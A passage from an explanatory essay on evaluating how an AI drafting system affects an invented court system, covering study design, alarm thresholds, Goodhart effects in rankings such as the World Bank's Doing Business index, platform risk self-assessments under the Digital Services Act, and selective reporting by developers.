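Spillovers can also exaggerate the estimated effect. The ministry might move clerks who are no longer needed in the first group to courts that still use the old procedure. If the extra help made those courts' results rise by 1 point instead of falling by 3, the estimated effect would be −15 − 1 = −16 points instead of −12. The evaluator should therefore record transfers of judges and clerks from the start. Comparing only with remote courts is less precise because there are fewer of them (in this example the standard error rises from 2.3 to 2.7 points), and remote courts may also differ in other ways.

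Comparing courts cannot detect a harm that affects all of them equally. For example, a contract with the company might give the ministry a new way to pressure the whole judiciary.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

The staggered design takes two years to show that the damage is growing. By then, the ministry may have dismissed the clerks who used to draft decisions, and new judges may never have learned to write their own. The main argument for early-warning indicators, which should change before serious damage occurs, is that some harms to institutions are hard to undo.

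Early-warning indicators usually measure the AI system instead of the institution. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so independent auditors could detect it by asking the same questions repeatedly and checking whether the replies become more politicised. The invented courts already have such a test, in which the evaluator runs 500 archived benefit claims through every update. The test takes a day, and the ministry could delay the update if the result looks suspicious.

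Acting on a weak signal makes sense if waiting would cost far more. The rule is

act if probability of harm × cost of the harm > cost of acting

If permanent damage to the courts would be 20 times as bad as pausing the system for a few months, a pause is worthwhile whenever the probability of that damage is above 5 percent.

The objection is that nobody knows the probability, because no court has yet lost its independence to an AI drafting system and provided a case on which to test the alarm. Suppose 100 courts install such systems and 2 would suffer permanent damage. An alarm that goes off in 90 percent of harmful cases and 10 percent of harmless ones would produce

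2 × 0.90 = 1.8 correct alarms

98 × 0.10 = 9.8 false alarms

About 16 percent of alarms would be correct, well above the 5 percent needed to justify a pause. But if the alarm went off in half of the harmless cases, there would be 49 false alarms and only 3.5 percent of all alarms would be correct, so pausing the system each time would do more harm than good.

This objection is strong, but it applies to only part of the problem. An evaluator can estimate the false alarm rate in advance by running the indicator in courts where nothing is wrong, since any alarm there is false. If that rate is 10 percent and 2 courts in 100 are really at risk, an alarm justifies a pause as long as the indicator detects at least 26 percent of the harmful cases. The evaluator can't verify that it does, but this requirement is much less demanding than detecting nearly all of them. The 2 in 100 figure is a guess,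 and a ministry that believes the risk is much lower could reasonably set a stricter threshold.

The right threshold may also vary between countries. *AI amplified democratic backsliding*, an account of the CORDA index by its creators, refers to a case-study project which found that democratic risks begin at lower levels of AI capability in authoritarian states, where power is easier to concentrate. A threshold chosen for courts in Denmark could therefore trigger an alarm too late in an authoritarian state.

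Even a good alarm will often be wrong, so the first response should be limited and easy to reverse. The ministry could hold back an update and have lawyers read a sample of the drafts, and fully suspend the system only if they find a real fault. It could also keep enough clerks to return to the old procedure, which would make the harm easier to reverse and reduce the need to act on weak evidence.

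## Reporting results that people will act on and try to influence

When the evaluator of the invented courts publishes the results, the ministry, the software company, judges and claimants will react, and some of their reactions can change next year's scores without changing how well the courts work. Suppose the ministry promises a bonus to courts with a short median time to decision. The software counts time only from when a claim is complete, so a clerk can send a claim back for a missing page and keep 30 days of waiting out of the record. The recorded time then falls from 100 days to 70, even though the claimant still waits 100.

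*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a paper on automated decision systems, relates this problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. The paper adds that the distortion is especially strong when a measure is tied to people's professional incentives, as this one is through the bonus.

### The Doing Business index

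The World Bank's Doing Business index is an unusually well-documented example, because investigators later read the staff's emails. From 2003, the Bank collected data on business regulation, mostly on the time, money and number of steps needed to comply. It scored 190 economies on ten topics, such as starting a company and paying taxes, and ranked them by their combined scores. With some exceptions, less regulation meant a better score. *Doing Business and Country Reforms* (2021), by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, notes that trade rules often protect health or safety and that the index paid too little attention to these benefits. A country could therefore have improved its score by dropping a useful health check on imported food.

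The Bank published its data for several years before it ranked countries. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) quotes a 2005 paper in which Bank staff argued for a single rank: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." Governments responded by setting targets. According to the Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, Indonesia aimed for the top 40, Morocco for the top 50 and Russia for the top 20. Doshi and colleagues found that governments chose reforms to improve their rank, and showed in a survey experiment that the ranking affected professional investors' opinions of a country.

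A government can legitimately change a law to move up a ranking if the new law is better. But Jakab and Kirchmair (2021) warn in *How to Develop the EU Justice Scoreboard into a Rule of Law Index* that a government may change a policy only to improve its score and leave the real problem alone.

### How China kept its rank

People who produce a ranking that governments care about also come under pressure. In 2021 the World Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate how irregular data got into two editions of *Doing Business*. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

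China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition and 85th in the final draft of the 2018 edition. Its score had improved, but similarly ranked countries had improved more. At the time, the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had the team recalculate China's result with Hong Kong's data included, which would have raised it to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected that option for political reasons. The team also considered using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, but the same rule would have raised other countries too.

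The team's leaders then looked for answers in China's data that someone could reasonably question. They changed three, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point and its rank returned to 78th. Since a change of less than one point moved China seven places, the countries in that part of the ranking were only about 0.14 points apart on average. An independent panel had warned the Bank in 2013 that small revisions could significantly change a country's rank, and had advised it to drop the overall ranking.

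Experts disagreed about the Chinese law behind the credit score, so the team could defend that change taken by itself. But the team was wrong to look for debatable answers in only one country and to change them in only one direction. Readers of the published data could not have seen that it did this.

In the 2020 edition, staff raised Saudi Arabia's score to put it ahead of Jordan on a list of the most improved countries. Saudi Arabia was also paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects the index covered. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who by then directed the department, had the team leave out three of Azerbaijan's reforms that he doubted were genuine. He told the investigators this was the right decision, although the team had confirmed most of the country's reforms.

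Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim had ordered improper changes and did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations", Taiwan News reported.

Staff did not report the irregularities internally until June 2020, more than two and a half years after the 2018 edition came out. Many had feared for their jobs, and there were few written rules they could accuse anyone of breaking. That December, the World Bank (2020) published corrections for the four affected countries and still planned to release the next edition. It abandoned the index in September 2021, calling trust in its research "vital" (World Bank, 2021).

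### A successor without an overall ranking

The Bank's replacement, Business Ready, covers ten topics and scores each on three pillars: regulation, public services and efficiency in practice. The World Bank's *General Methodology* describes surveys of firms as well as experts, whose opinions alone can miss how rules work in practice. The Bank also publishes the detailed data so that others can reproduce the scores. *Business Ready 2025* covers 101 economies, and the Bank plans wider coverage for 2026.

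The new report does not rank countries by a single score, but other people do. The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026) quotes a Philippine official who welcomed his country's ranking of 53rd out of 101. The New Times' *Rwanda takes top spot in Africa's 2025 business rankings* gives Rwanda's three pillar scores as 72.54, 59.81 and 71.47. Anyone can average these to get 67.9, then do the same for every other country and rank them.

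Separate scores still help, because a reader can see that Rwanda's public services lag behind its regulation. But an evaluator who publishes separate scores for the invented courts should expect the ministry to combine them in whatever way looks best.

The Independent Evaluation Group also concluded that the Bank should avoid using global indicators as explicit targets for reform. Likewise, the justice ministry shouldn't tie the software company's payments to the evaluator's results.

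### When a bad score does harm

A low score can damage an institution even if nobody manipulates the score. In *Pitfalls of Measuring the Rule of Law*, Tom Ginsburg (2011) warned that "a bad image can become a self-fulfilling prophecy". Jakab and Kirchmair illustrate his argument with corruption. If the news reports that corruption is widespread, people may come to see it as acceptable, and actual corruption may increase.

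Suppose the invented courts' true quality is 0.70, but biased experts give them a published score of 0.60. Suppose also that for every 0.10 the published score is below 0.70, the next year's true quality is 0.03 below 0.70, because good lawyers turn down jobs as judges and more people try to bribe judges. The next year, true quality is 0.67. If the experts are still 0.10 too harsh, they publish 0.57, which lowers true quality slightly further. It eventually settles at about 0.66. An evaluator who then examined the courts would find that they had declined, and might conclude that the first score had been accurate.

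Nobody knows how large this effect is for courts. A low score can also lead a government to make improvements, as low scores in Doing Business sometimes did. The possibility still matters for AI, because exaggerated reports that chatbots decided an election could reduce trust in a fair result.

Careful wording reduces the risk. Two years after the invented courts adopted the system, judges corrected 45 percent of the seriously flawed drafts in a test. A newspaper might report that judges get more than half of their cases wrong. If 5 percent of real drafts are seriously flawed and judges miss 55 percent of those, the share of decisions affected is

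0.05 × 0.55 = 2.75 percent

That is still a serious problem, but a claimant shouldn't conclude from it that going to court is pointless.

### Companies that assess themselves

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large platforms assess the risks of their own services, so the company that might receive a bad result also writes the report. *From First to Second Iteration* (Civil Liberties Union for Europe and European Partnership for Democracy, 2026) compares the sections on civic discourse and elections in the reports that platforms published in November 2024 and November 2025.

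In the first round, the two groups found that most companies focused on disinformation and deliberate misuse. The reports largely overlooked problems such as the wrongful removal of political posts, the role of influencers and the unequal promotion of politicians. They described recommendation algorithms only in general terms and gave little evidence that any safeguard worked.

The second round was little better. The companies listed many safeguards but gave no baseline figures, no measurable outcomes and no comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although influencers and young users play a larger part in politics on Instagram. Liberties and the EPD rated five companies on a scale with five levels, from "very weak" to "very strong":

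| Company | Analysis of its own design | Breadth of risks covered | Evidence that safeguards work | Openness about staff and consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

No company scored above "limited", the middle level. The ratings are open to question because Liberties and the EPD campaign on these issues, and they list the questions they asked but not how the answers add up to a rating. They also didn't rate the first round on the same scale, so the table can't show whether a company improved. Their finding that the reports lack outcome data is stronger evidence, because anyone can check it.

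The companies describe their services more favourably. According to Liberties and the EPD, LinkedIn argues that its professional focus reduces the risks, and Google mentions its recommendation systems mainly to say they work safely. TikTok acknowledges that content can spread rapidly but reports no negative findings. X discusses more kinds of risk than most, including people's reluctance to speak.

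The companies also have a reasonable defence. The law sets no scale for these risks, and it lets companies leave confidential information out of the published reports, so regulators may have seen data that the reviewers haven't. Details of how a platform detects fake accounts could help the people who create them. But that risk doesn't justify leaving out a figure such as the average range of political sources that users see, which would do little to help anyone evade detection.

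The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, published its second annual overview in July 2026, drawing on reports about 23 platforms and two search engines. Under the Digital Services Act, the Board is meant to identify best practices, but it lists what companies do without calling any of it good or best. It says that nothing in the overview assesses compliance, and that it aims to identify best practices in later editions.

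Liberties and the EPD had criticised the first overview, from November 2025, for blaming bad actors and treating platform design as largely neutral. The second overview acknowledges, in its discussion of risks to children, that business models built on maximising engagement can lead to harmful design choices. That partly answers the criticism, but voters still can't tell from either overview whether any platform's safeguards protected an election.

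### A reporting format for the invented courts

A short standard table makes it harder for an evaluator, a ministry or a company to leave out the inconvenient parts of a result. This is how the evaluator might fill it in after three years:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Thin: access to justice, judicial independence, and reasoned and predictable decisions. Judges must be able to explain a decision and to depart from a draft in practice. |
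| Indicators of system behaviour | Fast-track claims that needed a hearing; archived benefit claims in which the draft favours the government |
| Indicators of response | Flawed test drafts that judges correct; losing parties who can explain why they lost |
| Indicators of institutional action | Median time to decision; matched claims that judges decide in opposite ways |
| Change in benefit claims | Access rose from 0.50 to 0.95, independence fell from 0.80 to 0.35, and reasoned decisions rose from 0.70 to 0.75. |
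| Combined result | Depends on the rule: the mean rose from 0.667 to 0.683, and the geometric mean fell from 0.654 to 0.629. |
| Evidence that AI was the cause | A lottery decided which of 30 courts got the system first. It lowered the share of flawed drafts that judges correct by 12 points after one year and 19 after two. |
| Uncertainty | 95 percent ranges: 7 to 17 points after one year, 12 to 26 after two. Transfers of judges may have made the first estimate about 2 points too low. |
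| Not measured | Corruption, the cost of going to court, people who never file a claim, and pressure on all courts at once |
| Who held the data | The ministry held the case files. The company held the logs of judges' edits and withheld four months of them. |
| Who paid | The ministry paid 70 percent and a research foundation 30 percent. The ministry saw the results two weeks early and could correct facts but not conclusions. |

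The range is wider after two years because the evaluator can compare ten courts with ten others instead of twenty, and because two years bring more random change than one.

The entry on what the evaluator did not measure needs to name specific omissions, as Adeleke and colleagues do for their index of responsible AI. Readers can't learn what was left out from a general warning that "all indicators have limitations".

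The table should come with a public log of every change made after the first complete draft. Machen and colleagues recommended that the Bank write down its procedures, keep rankings within the team until they were final, and have outsiders audit the data regularly. A public log would have made it easy to notice three late changes that all raised China's score.

### Setting a threshold for action

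Officials also need to know what result should make them act. In the invented courts, the evaluator runs 500 archived benefit claims through each update and counts the drafts that favour the government. Suppose the count varies by chance between harmless updates, with a standard deviation of 10, and 5 updates in 100 contain interference that adds 25 drafts on average. A lower threshold for delaying an update catches more interference but also delays more harmless updates.

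The table gives the results per 100 updates. A false alarm causes a short delay, which counts as a loss of 1. Delay after a correct alarm is not counted.

| Alarm if the count rises by more than | False alarms | Missed cases | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | Total cost if a miss costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.3 | 22 | 16 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.5 | 33 | 5 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 69 | 7 |

The lowest of these thresholds is best if missing interference is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the middle one is best if it is only twice as bad. A conventional test of statistical significance would put the threshold at about 20, so an evaluator who uses it by default is judging how much worse one error is than the other, perhaps without noticing. The ministry and the public should help make that judgement before the results arrive. The ministry shouldn't make it alone, because it is a party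 in the benefit cases and might prefer a high threshold.

Publishing a threshold also lets a company keep each change just below it. If only a rise of more than 10 drafts triggers an alert, four updates that each add 9 drafts will add 36 without triggering one. The evaluator should therefore compare each update with the original version as well as the previous one.

### What "no effect detected" means

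A small study can fail to find a large harm. The usual measure of what a study could have found is its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting. For a conventional test, this is about 2.8 times the standard error. The first-year comparison of the invented courts had a standard error of 2.3 points, so

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × 2.3 = 6.4 points

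Suppose the courts decide 60,000 claims a year and 5 percent of the drafts, or 3,000, are seriously flawed. If the share of these that judges corrected fell by 6.4 percentage points, about 190 more people a year would get a flawed decision. A study that reported only "no effect detected" could easily have missed a harm slightly smaller than that. The evaluator would need about four times as many courts to halve the minimum detectable effect, and the country has only 30.

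It also helps to decide in advance how small an effect would be unimportant. Suppose the evaluator and the ministry agree that a fall of 5 points in the share of flawed drafts that judges correct would be serious. Three possible results would then support different conclusions:

| Estimate and 95 percent range | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −12 (−17 to −7) | The system does serious harm. |
| −3 (−7.5 to 1.5) | The study is inconclusive. |
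| −1 (−3 to 1) | Any harm is probably below the agreed limit. |

The second and third results are both statistically insignificant, so a company could announce either one as "no effect detected", but only the third is reassuring.

### When the developer controls the data

Public scores can influence companies as well as governments. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) cites Lauren Kogen's study of an index that ranked 26 technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read the index's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced the companies. AI companies therefore also have an incentive to improve their scores, including in ways that don't improve the practices being scored.

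AI evaluators can also face conflicts of interest like the World Bank's, which needed money from governments that it ranked. An evaluator may depend on a developer for funding, or may need the developer's permission to use the data again next year. Dependence on data access is easy to overlook because it involves no payment, but it can make an evaluator cautious even when a foundation funds the whole study.

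Selective reporting is a more serious problem with AI than it was with Doing Business because those being measured have more control over the data. A government could complain about its rank or pressure local experts, but it couldn't easily stop the Bank from asking other lawyers how long it took to register a company. But for most of the metrics CERRE proposed for elections, only the platforms hold the data. Suppose a platform tracks 20 measures of political content that go up and down at random. In a typical year about ten will improve, and the platform can publish only those. Every figure will be correct, but the report will describe progress that didn't happen. Reporting against an agreed list of measures, and showing a gap for each one the company withholds, prevents this.

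A developer can also change its product much faster than a government can change its courts. If auditors publish their questions, a company can correct its answers to them within days and leave similar errors in place. An improvement like the one States United Democracy Center found in ChatGPT's answers about voting is more convincing when the second round of tests includes questions the company has never seen. Auditors should therefore keep some questions secret and replace the ones they publish.

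Secret questions don't help with usage data, because only the company records what its users or judges do. The Bank's auditors could reconstruct how staff had changed China's score because the Bank kept earlier versions of the data. If a software company holds the only copy of the invented courts' logs, nobody can tell whether it has deleted or altered any. The ministry could require the company to send a copy, with the claimants' names removed, to an independent archive every night. The evaluator could then check past months even if the company stopped cooperating.
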